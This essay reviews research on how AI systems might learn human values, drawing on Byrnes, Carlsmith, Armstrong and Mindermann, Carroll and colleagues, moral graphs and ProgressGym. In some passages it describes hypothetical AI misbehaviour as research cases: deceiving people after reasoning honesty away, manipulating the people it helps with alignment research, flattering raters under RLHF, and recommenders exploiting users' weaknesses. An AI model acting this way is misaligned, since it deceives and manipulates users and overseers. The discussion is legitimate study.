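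In the same argument, the AI is compared with couples who use birth control. Most people today see no error in what these couples do, but a survey taken before contraception would have found much less agreement, so people may have decided what their "true" values were only after the change. A critic objects that human desires come from many kinds of past reward, and that people who enjoy sex are not trying to seize control of a reward signal. That is a fair objection to calling birth control wireheading, but it does not remove the worry that people who have already changed will approve of the change, which Wentworth also had about his button.

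### Updating desires too much or too little

Steven Byrnes studies how a future AI might learn the way brains do, and his *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a dilemma for anyone who trains such a system. He distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates her beliefs but wants the same things as before, while someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant acquires a desire to do it again.

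If the AI's desires keep updating forever, they will fit its reward more and more closely, including any mistakes its designers made in writing the reward. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the AI may kidnap people's families to make them approve. Such an AI, like the share-price AI, discards every desire that does not serve the reward, including the ones its designers hoped to instil.

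The designers could instead stop the updates at some point and let the AI keep the desires it has by then as ends. Byrnes's minor objection is that the result depends on which desires the AI acquired early, much as Fred's boredom depended on the order of his reflections. His major objection is that the AI's desires rest on concepts such as "human flourishing", which are loose bundles of associations and will shift as it learns. A person who wonders whether some strange new way of life counts as flourishing will repeatedly consult her own moral reactions. An AI that had the concept without those reactions might form a preference almost at random, or end up indifferent.

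People seem to keep some desires by updating them only under certain conditions. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He suggests that people learn compassion when others are physically present, and that the brain largely suspends this learning when they are absent, so getting away with distant harm doesn't teach us to stop minding it. An AI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour would learn from every harm it got away with.

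This is an attractive way to keep a proxy, since compassion learned from the people around us still applies to people we will never meet. Byrnes admits that his account of the brain is simplified, and he thinks a similar mechanism can preserve a fear of harmless spiders, because the thought of a spider sets off the same alarm each time and nothing corrects it. So someone would still have to decide which of an AI's desires to protect from updating, and he proposes no general way to do that.

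One of Byrnes's readers is more hopeful, because language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unusual cases using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes anticipates a similar objection and replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that look strange to us may be familiar to a model. He thinks a real test would be as new to the model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He tends to expect blatant failures, but concedes that this is a "vibe" and that he doesn't have much of a crisp argument for it.

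### AIs that revise intuitions as philosophers do

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks philosophers already have a practice for extending concepts to new cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he describes how a philosopher moves back and forth between her intuitions about particular cases and a general principle. Her intuitions have substantial but finite weight, so she can give one up if necessary, and the principle's simplicity and appeal also count. She hopes to reach a reflective equilibrium, in which her intuitions and the principle fit together as well as possible. In terms of Hanna's score, λ is above zero but not so high that she can never overturn a judgement.

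Philosophers who follow this practice still reach different equilibria. Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and suspects there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this question. People may still care that an AI extends them their way, simply because it is theirs. He therefore wants AIs to do human-like philosophy, which may differ from philosophy that is correct in some absolute sense. An AI that started with all of Hanna's judgements but used a much lower λ could end up with a morality she would hate.

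Carlsmith acknowledges that reflection can be dangerous. An AI might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begin to deceive people. The utilitarian demotes honesty in the same way, but an AI may be much more powerful than she is. Still, he doesn't think an AI's philosophy has to match ours exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest enough in the cases that matter, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone as undesirable.

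He expects capable AIs to know how people would reason about a hard case, and thinks it will be harder to get them to reason that way themselves. *Value Generalisation 2* is less confident that they will know. Its author told a recent Claude model about a small, pale fellow whom someone was gripping by the neck and calling too stupid to be human. The description was based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. The model recognised the story and insisted that the fellow was human, but never asked whether he might be a chicken. One prompt proves little about AIs in general, but this one illustrates a step that Hanna's score leaves out. Someone has to describe a case properly before anyone can weigh a judgement about it.

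Carlsmith gives manipulation as a case where an AI's philosophy has to be close to ours quite early. People will probably rely on advanced AIs for help with alignment research, and those AIs may be able to influence people in ways that people don't understand. The AIs will have to work out which of these new kinds of influence count as manipulation. They can't safely decide by asking people afterwards whether they mind, because a successful manipulator could make sure they don't.

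## Inferring values from people who make mistakes and change their minds

An AI that weighed moral principles as carefully as Hanna does would still have to learn what other people value, much of it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function (a score for each thing a person might do) that best explains a record of that person's behaviour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a program that learned helicopter stunts this way by observing a human pilot, and ended up flying better than the pilot.

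The pilot was an expert, so the flying was good evidence of what the pilot was trying to do. Most people are less expert at getting what they want. A method that assumes they are experts will count their mistakes as values, but correcting for those mistakes first requires knowing which of their habits are mistakes.

### One doughnut, three explanations

Suppose Nadia passes a box of doughnuts in her office every morning and always eats one. At least three explanations fit.

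| Explanation | Score for eating | Score for refusing | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and values doughnuts | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Eats |
| She values her health but gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score unless sugar is within reach | Eats |
| She is anti-rational and dislikes doughnuts | 0 | 1 | Takes the lower score | Eats |

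An AI that tried to help would buy more doughnuts for the first Nadia and hide the box from the other two.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person's behaviour as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R. The reward represents what she wants, and the planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and lapses. In symbols, p(R) = π, where her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. An observer sees only π.

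Watching Nadia for longer doesn't rule out the first explanation. If she asks a colleague to hide the box, she looks like someone struggling with temptation, but a defender of the first explanation can reply that she values eating doughnuts when they are in front of her and values having them hidden when they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Nadia's whole policy, and they prove that for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy. The proof is very short, because a planner can ignore the reward and just produce the behaviour.

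The same problem arises for Ines. She may value full shelves, or she may value not going hungry and, because of her childhood, plan badly for it. The first reading puts her preference for full shelves in R and keeps it as an end, while the second puts it in p and discards it as an error. Her behaviour in the shop can't determine which reading is right.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

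Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, won't pick out the sensible planner and reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits Nadia, applying the planner p to the reward R gives her whole policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.

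Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum because building them from the policy takes only a few short steps. In one, the planner produces whatever Nadia does and the reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. Every habit she has is then a value, and she never makes a mistake. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that pair makes everything she does a mistake.

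A sensible pair needs information that isn't in the policy, such as how strongly sugar tempts Nadia. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is only a conjecture, since nobody can write down the sensible pair and measure it. But a simpler point is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity. We can reverse both halves of any sensible pair, so that Nadia wants the opposite of what she seemed to want, and her planner treats each reward as the sensible planner would have treated its opposite. If the sensible pair describes a Nadia who values her health but lapses near sugar, the reversed Nadia wants to be unhealthy and usually acts against that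 wish, but satisfies it when she eats the doughnut. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is longer only by the instruction to reverse, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

### What researchers add

An observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Many methods assume that people usually choose what is best for them and otherwise err at random. This works badly for Nadia, because random errors wouldn't lead her to a doughnut every morning, so an observer using such a method would conclude that she is very fond of doughnuts. Other researchers build in a bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. That might reveal Nadia's wish to be healthy, but only because the researchers had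 already decided that impatience is a bias.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give everyday examples of these assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Others rank a person's preferences, for instance by putting moral values above tastes, or idealise them by removing unconscious prejudices and fears. Programmers may add such assumptions without realising it when they correct what look like obvious errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

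People manage without a list because they share many of these assumptions and often agree about when a friend is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when a researcher argued for the other answer. Any account of Nadia's errors will therefore depend partly on who wrote it and when.

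### Partial preferences

More information about how a person thinks could help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong hand at poker, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call. Someone who could observe Alice's thinking could tell which was true by checking whether she was working out the odds or studying Bob, provided they could also tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

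Armstrong later tried to build a person's values from evidence of this kind. He starts from partial preferences, which people have when they picture a simplified situation and feel that one version of it is better. For example, someone may think that she should help a drowning person if it is easy. "Drowning" and "help" are vague, but they have clear central examples. Armstrong would have an AI treat the preference as strong in those cases and weaker in borderline ones, where the person's views about her own preferences matter more. He counts people's attitudes to their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves.

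Nadia has one partial preference when she imagines the taste of a doughnut and another when she imagines her next blood test. She may also wish she could resist the doughnut. Armstrong's approach would include all three in her values, and would treat the wish as a reason to give the craving less weight. If she thinks instead that people fuss too much about sugar, the craving would keep its weight. Like the third condition of CEV, this favours the proxies that a person is glad to have.

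One critic, who still considered this the most promising approach to learning values, pointed out that it needs assumptions of its own. When Nadia imagines what her mother would say about the doughnut, her brain contains a small model of her mother, including her mother's preferences. The AI needs a way to know that those preferences are not Nadia's. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to find such models in a brain within ten years. Armstrong conceded that the neuroscience was mostly science fiction for now, but hoped the idea would help people recognise when someone's stated preferences were unreliable.

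### The misinformed smoker

Mistakes of fact are easier to identify. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes someone who values smoking because he falsely believes it has a negligible effect on his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

Its formula for value at least separates the parts of the problem. An outcome's value is its intrinsic value to the person plus the difference he expects it to make to other things he values. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 2 to him and staying healthy is worth 10. If he believes smoking lowers his chance of staying healthy by 0.01, he values smoking at 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. If it actually lowers that chance by 0.4, its value by his own standards is 2 − 4 = −2.

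His wish to smoke depends on a false belief, which makes it the first of Brandt's kinds of mistaken desire, and hardly any theory of extrapolation would keep it. The obvious response for an AI is to tell him the facts. But the pleasure he gets from smoking isn't an error. If it were worth 5 to him instead of 2, smoking would still have a net value of 1 once he knew the risks, and he would keep smoking.

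The formula can also represent a proxy that has become an end. When someone takes up running only to lose weight, running has no intrinsic value to her, but a year later its intrinsic value may be considerable. An observer who sees her run can't tell how much of its value to her is intrinsic. De Font-Reaulx suggests filling such gaps by reasoning from a person's other values, as people already do. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu jab, an AI should infer that she wants to avoid flu, not that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This reasoning is sensible in both cases, but applied to the runner, it could lead an AI to offer her an easier way to lose weight even if she no longer runs for that reason.

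### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

An AI needs to know how people make mistakes to tell a craving from a value, and it could use that knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers.

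Let a be the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and b the squared distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on her. She watches to the end with probability e^(−a−b), but she gains 10 − 100a from watching, compared with 0 from doing something else. A video with a = 0.05 and b = 0.5 is worth 5 to her, and she has a 58% chance of finishing it. One with a = 0.15 and b = 0.1 is worth −5, with a 78% chance that she finishes it. A system designed to keep her watching will choose the second.

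Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system given both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off each time. One that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. Among the systems built to keep people watching, the one initially given only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their irrationalities.

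The result is partly built into the model, because only the preference features affect what users gain. The harm also depended on the system's goal, since the system that chose for the users' benefit did no harm. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that an AI with the wrong goal is more dangerous when it knows people's weaknesses than when it knows only their values.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is good advice but hard to follow, because somebody still has to decide which features people value and which are tricks that exploit their biases. For example, a cliffhanger can be a trick to hold an audience, but some people love cliffhangers and consider them part of the genre.

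### Watching someone who is still learning

So far, the people being observed have had settled habits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes. In one of its examples, a person we'll call Mina tries several genres of film before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. The observer sees which genre Mina chooses each evening, but not how much she enjoys it, and tries to work out what she likes. If she chooses a musical in the first week, that is weak evidence that she likes musicals, because she may have been experimenting.

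The researchers need some assumption about how well Mina learns. Her regret is the enjoyment she would have had by choosing her best genre every evening, minus the enjoyment she actually had. They call a learner "no-regret" if her average regret per evening shrinks towards zero, even if her total regret keeps growing. For example, if Mina's total regret is at most the square root of the number of evenings, it is at most 10 units after 100 evenings and 100 units after 10,000, so the upper limit on her average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01 units per evening.

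An observer of a no-regret learner such as Mina can do well by guessing each time that her favourite is whatever she chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, acting on these guesses would lose at most one unit more enjoyment than the limit on Mina's own regret. When the best choice depends on the situation, such as whether Mina is alone or with her children, the same method works for each situation separately.

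In general, the observer can't learn anything more. Suppose Mina watches a thriller on the first evening and never watches anything else. She may like every genre equally or enjoy only thrillers. She has no regret in either case, and the observer could never learn which is true by watching her.

That would not be enough for many extrapolations. In the case of the eater who valued both sweetness and calories, an observer who knew only that fruit was her favourite couldn't tell whether to offer her the dessert or the paste when the fruit ran out.

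Abdel Sadek and colleagues can recover more if they assume that the learner is Boltzmann-rational. She then chooses every option sometimes, with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is her current estimate of how much she will enjoy it and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and Mina settles into choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and musicals 10%. She chooses thrillers twice as often as comedies, so she must value them more by ln 2, or about 0.69. She chooses comedies three times as often as musicals, so she must value them more by ln 3, or about 1.10.

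The researchers prove that an observer who reasons from these frequencies will estimate all the differences more and more accurately, provided that Mina tries every genre and her own estimates approach the truth quickly enough. They conjecture, but don't prove, a similar guarantee for predicting her choice probabilities. The observer must also know β, because the same choices would imply differences half as large if β were 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Mina might watch a musical every tenth evening because her sister visits, which would reveal nothing about how much she likes musicals.

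Both kinds of learner are also assumed to be discovering tastes they have had all along. That may be true of Mina, but it isn't true of Jane, who didn't yet love music when she enrolled in her music class.

### Bob before and after

If a person's preferences change, a designer has to decide which of them an AI should serve. The choice is harder when the AI can cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

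In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose leaving him as he is scores 0 and the AI has three turns.

| Whose preferences count | Showing conspiracies three times | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
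| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

An AI that maximised either of the last two scores would convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that systems trained to maximise clicks resemble the second row, because a click reflects what someone wants at that moment. Training on human feedback resembles the third, because people judge an answer after they have read it. This rewards a model for winning them over by any means, including flattery.

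The first row also has drawbacks, although it looks safest. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will pull him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man, also called Derek, who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every moment of it at −10.

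Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, which rules out any help the AI could give in improving them. Another covers only the next step, which prevents long-term schemes but rewards clickbait. A third judges everything by one privileged set of preferences, and they list CEV as an example. Somebody then has to justify choosing those preferences, and serving them may still turn a person into someone who no longer has them, as happened to Derek.

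The most cautious of the eight permits a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but only because doing nothing is the one policy that passes. It would be a poor rule for a teacher. Suppose an AI tutor could play symphonies to Jane, who would rate each lesson −100 at first and +100 once she had learned to love music. Her table would be the same as Bob's, so the rule would forbid the lessons, yet few people would want the tutor to leave her alone.

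Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence seem desirable. So the right objective may depend on something the scores don't contain, just as the difference between Nadia's values and her errors depends on something her behaviour doesn't contain. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

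### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept this model of changing preferences but reject the cautious rule, because following it would often mean doing nothing. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this is not bad in itself. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values.

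The AI may then try to improve someone's well-being, but only within five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between her layers. The result should be one she does not reject when she looks back on it. The AI must not change her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as a human tutor's influence on a student. It must not worsen the factual errors her preferences depend on. Where it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

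The constraint on factual errors is the most useful of these, because it lets us distinguish Bob from Jane without first deciding whose preferences count. Conspiracy theories would usually give Bob false beliefs, whereas symphonies needn't give Jane any. The constraint also partly answers the question about the smoker. The AI must not reinforce his mistake about the risks, and may correct it where the evidence is reliable.

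A person's approval in hindsight is a weaker safeguard, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran judge the result by the person's preferences at the end, so this constraint has the same weakness as the third row of Bob's table. The constraint on conflict could do harm in a case like Leo's, where an AI could satisfy it by removing what is left of his fondness for Sunday chess with his grandfather.

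Kanwal and Tran don't claim their constraints are the only correct ones, and they leave open how to measure conflict or influence and how much of either to allow. They add that comparing the AI's influence with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. Ines's case is milder. She has no false beliefs about her shelves, and the constraints would limit how quickly an AI could talk her out of her tins, but they don't determine whether it should try.

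## Two experiments that build on earlier values

Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories shows that a person's later preferences are not necessarily better. Extrapolating from a record of changing values therefore requires some way to tell improvement from mere change. Two early experiments from 2024 tried to find one. The first asked members of the public which changes they considered wise. The second looked for trends in nine centuries of text and continued them.

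### Interviews about values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions and discussed how a chatbot like ChatGPT should answer it. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he won't do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The third is about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

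The researchers define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants it to be open and good for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value. The interviews therefore exclude mere means, but not proxies that have become ends. If Ines considers looking after her shelves part of living well, her love of them counts.

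A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, it might ask what good the rule was meant to protect, or when they had lived by it. It then wrote a values card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. The list distinguishes values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty may attend to the limits of their evidence, while another attends to whether their words feel true to them. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 cards.

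One participant began by saying that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said that she would have had an abortion then, but that her faith had since matured. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because the interview moved from a slogan to a personal value.

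But she objected that she couldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions, and she accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The transcript ends without a corrected card. The card also omits her claim that abortion kills someone. The method treats that claim as a stand-in for something more personal, but she may have meant it literally. If so, the interview discarded something she cared about before anyone compared her value with another.

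### From discipline to curiosity

The researchers next needed to know which values improve on others. By their definition, a person considers a new value wiser than an old one in some context if, once she has learned to choose by the new one, she no longer needs the old one there. She may no longer need it because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other things that matter.

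GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the earlier value to the later one and labelled it with the context. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

In one story about dealing with a lack of motivation, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success. She kept to her routines and followed her role models, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led her to read about it for hours without forcing herself. She concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve. Participants agreed that she had gained wisdom.

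The card for discipline listed four things to pay attention to, and not all of them carry over to the card for curiosity. The curiosity card keeps the sense of achievement, because GPT-4 had identified achievement and personal growth as the purpose of discipline. It also keeps role models and inspiring examples, though the narrator now finds them among curious people. It drops strategies for instilling discipline. So curiosity takes over the purpose of discipline, and discipline itself is discarded in this context, though it might still be chosen over curiosity in others. The new card doesn't balance the two values, because it doesn't help a parent decide when a child should do dull homework anyway.

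Discipline is a proxy for achievement here only because the story presents it that way. A violinist who loves the regularity of her daily scales would lose something by making the change, and the story doesn't mention that loss. The boy in the parent's question may already be curious about what is on his computer, and may never become curious about long division. One could write an equally persuasive story about someone who followed her curiosity through six abandoned hobbies before she learned to finish things. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing the reverse story to another group would be a good way to test how much it does.

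Participants did not treat every change as a gain. For example, they judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be better, so the graph keeps both without ranking them.

### How the graph picks a winner

The researchers ranked the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them. A value ranks highly if it improves on other values that rank highly. In an invented example, curiosity improves on both discipline and strictness, and patience improves on curiosity. Each value starts with one point, and 85% of its total is added to the value that improves on it. Discipline and strictness have 1 point each, curiosity has 1 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.7, and patience has 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. Patience ranks highest, although curiosity improves on more values directly.

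Discipline helped patience win, even though nobody compared the two. The graph thus keeps the earlier value as evidence of where to go next, but gives it no weight against the winner. This works only if judgements of wisdom carry over from one step to the next. The researchers say this seems to hold for at least one step, and that longer chains need more research. Each change in a series could look wise, and the series could still lead to a value that a person at the start would have good reason to refuse.

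The researchers hope that this ranking brings out expertise. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations.

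About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The moral graph also scored higher on the survey's questions about legitimacy than two comparison exercises in which people voted on short statements about how an AI should behave.

The result most relevant to what extrapolation may discard is less clear. The researchers showed participants their own value alongside one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. They report that 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, but an appendix describes what seems to be the same result as 89% endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. A voter can accept that an election was fair and still think her candidate was better, so the first finding doesn't establish the second.

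Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with CEV, which in their view treats people as black boxes. Anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a winning value back to the people who proposed it. The researchers hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values and arrows, and that people could check each step. This safeguard is attractive, but it relies on people being able to judge stories written by something much cleverer than GPT-4. The sample was entirely American, and the researchers don't know how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

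### Thick models of value

Three of the moral graph's creators have since developed the idea with a much larger group. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that it isn't enough to align an AI with the company that runs it if the company's own goals conflict with what people value. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, which they call full-stack alignment. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a proxy for the one before, and none of them captures the connection she wanted, much as Leo's rating didn't capture chess with his grandfather.

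They partly blame how designers represent values. A ranking of preferences can record that someone scrolled instead of calling a friend, but not whether she did so from conviction, habit or addiction. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose a more structured alternative, a "thick model of value". It might restrict what counts as a value, tie values to real practices, or require a new value to demonstrably improve on an old one.

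The moral graph is their main worked example. They also explain more fully how one value can balance two others. Someone torn between honesty and tact may come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which can explain when each should come first. Honesty and tact are treated more gently than discipline was, because both survive as parts of respect. But someone who thinks she should tell the truth even when respect doesn't call for it would have to give up that part of her honesty.

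Edelman and colleagues want thick models to separate lasting values from fads and addictions without imposing one vision of a good life. An assistant built this way might ask a user who wants to be healthy whether she cares about vitality and joy in exercise before it optimises her blood test results. That would have helped the couple with the Fitbits. But a miser may sincerely regard hoarding as part of living well, so his love of money would pass the moral graph's test for a value. To exclude it, somebody would have to decide that he was wrong about living well, which is the kind of judgement Edelman and colleagues hope to avoid.

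They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and they leave open how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. Their paper extends the original proposal but does not independently test it.

### Nine centuries of preferences

Edelman's group also objects that preference models make the rejection of slavery look arbitrary, because they record that people changed their minds but not why. The same objection can be made against the other 2024 experiment, *ProgressGym*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues. They worry that AIs trained on today's judgements will reinforce them, including moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, so they want AIs to learn from how values have changed in the past.

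They gathered 38 gigabytes of books, legal documents and other texts dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained a small and a large version of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts, making 18 models in all. Each model stands in for the people of its century. To compare two models, the researchers put 5,104 moral questions to each, summarised its answers as scores on 19 dimensions, and measured how similar the two sets of scores were.

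In each of three tasks, an AI moves through the centuries and learns from the preferences of each century's model. In Follow, it has to match the values of the current century. In Predict, it scores well by matching the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the model standing in for humanity also learns from the AI's answers, and the score depends on how close that model comes to the historical models of later centuries.

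The simplest algorithms, called "lifelong", retrain the AI on the current century's preferences at every step. "Extrapolative" algorithms retrain it on a forecast of a future century's preferences. One test question is whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. Let +1 stand for disagreeing and −1 for agreeing. A straight-line forecast repeats the last change, so it equals the present preference plus that change, or twice the present preference minus the past one.

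| Past century | Present century | Forecast for the next |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 × 1 − (−1) = +3 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 |

A preference with a forecast of +3 appears three times in the training data, and no preference appears more than five times. A view that has just changed therefore counts for three times as much as one that has held steady. The AI learns to prefer self-expression more strongly because people once valued being a team player. The old preference is kept only as evidence of what to move away from. If people in the past cared too much about loyalty and people today care too little, the forecast will make today's mistake worse.

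The paper labels this rule inconsistently. Its general definition takes differences between successive centuries M times and sets the result to zero. With M = 2, this gives next − 2 × present + past = 0, which is the straight line in the table. With M = 1, the forecast repeats the present. But a theorem in the appendix uses M for the degree of the fitted curve, which makes the straight line M = 1 and a curve through three centuries M = 2.

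Such a curve can produce very odd forecasts. Suppose people agreed with the team-player statement two centuries ago (−1), then changed their minds and kept the new view (+1, +1). The successive changes are +2 and 0, so the curve continues with −2 and −4, and the forecast two centuries ahead is −5. The AI would be trained to agree very strongly with the abandoned view, although nobody had shown any sign of returning to it.

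### Whether the forecasts helped

Qiu and colleagues tested the algorithms on the smaller models with two standard methods of training on preferences, DPO and RLHF. These are the DPO scores when each round of training built on the one before:

| Algorithm | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.034 | 31.683 | 36.650 |
| Extrapolative, M = 1, one century ahead | 6.947 | 31.328 | 36.538 |
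| Extrapolative, M = 2, two centuries ahead | 6.678 | 30.073 | 38.959 |

Copying the present predicted the future slightly better than extrapolating did. With RLHF, the M = 2 version did better than the lifelong one on the first two tasks, and its best Predict score was 29.489, compared with 23.251 for the lifelong version. But none of the RLHF scores on Predict matched the lifelong algorithm with DPO. On Coevolve, extrapolating with RLHF damaged the models so badly they could no longer follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. So far, the results give little reason to think that extrapolating away from the past is a good way to predict how values will change.

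The historical models may also represent past values poorly. When a user asks the thirteenth-century model how God and the king are related, its answer calls God the ultimate ruler of all creation and adds that many monarchies consider the king to be appointed by God. That sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. On some moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the similarity may instead come partly from Llama 3, the modern model from which they were all built. Another language model had tidied the texts and put the older ones into modern English, which could have removed some differences.

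The researchers accept that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values. They add that the texts are overwhelmingly in English and that the mix of sources changes over time, so an apparent change in values may only reflect a change in which texts survived. Their method also can't produce a new moral concept, because it only strengthens or weakens answers to fixed questions. They think new concepts have been a main cause of moral progress, and suggest that AIs might help find them by doing moral philosophy.

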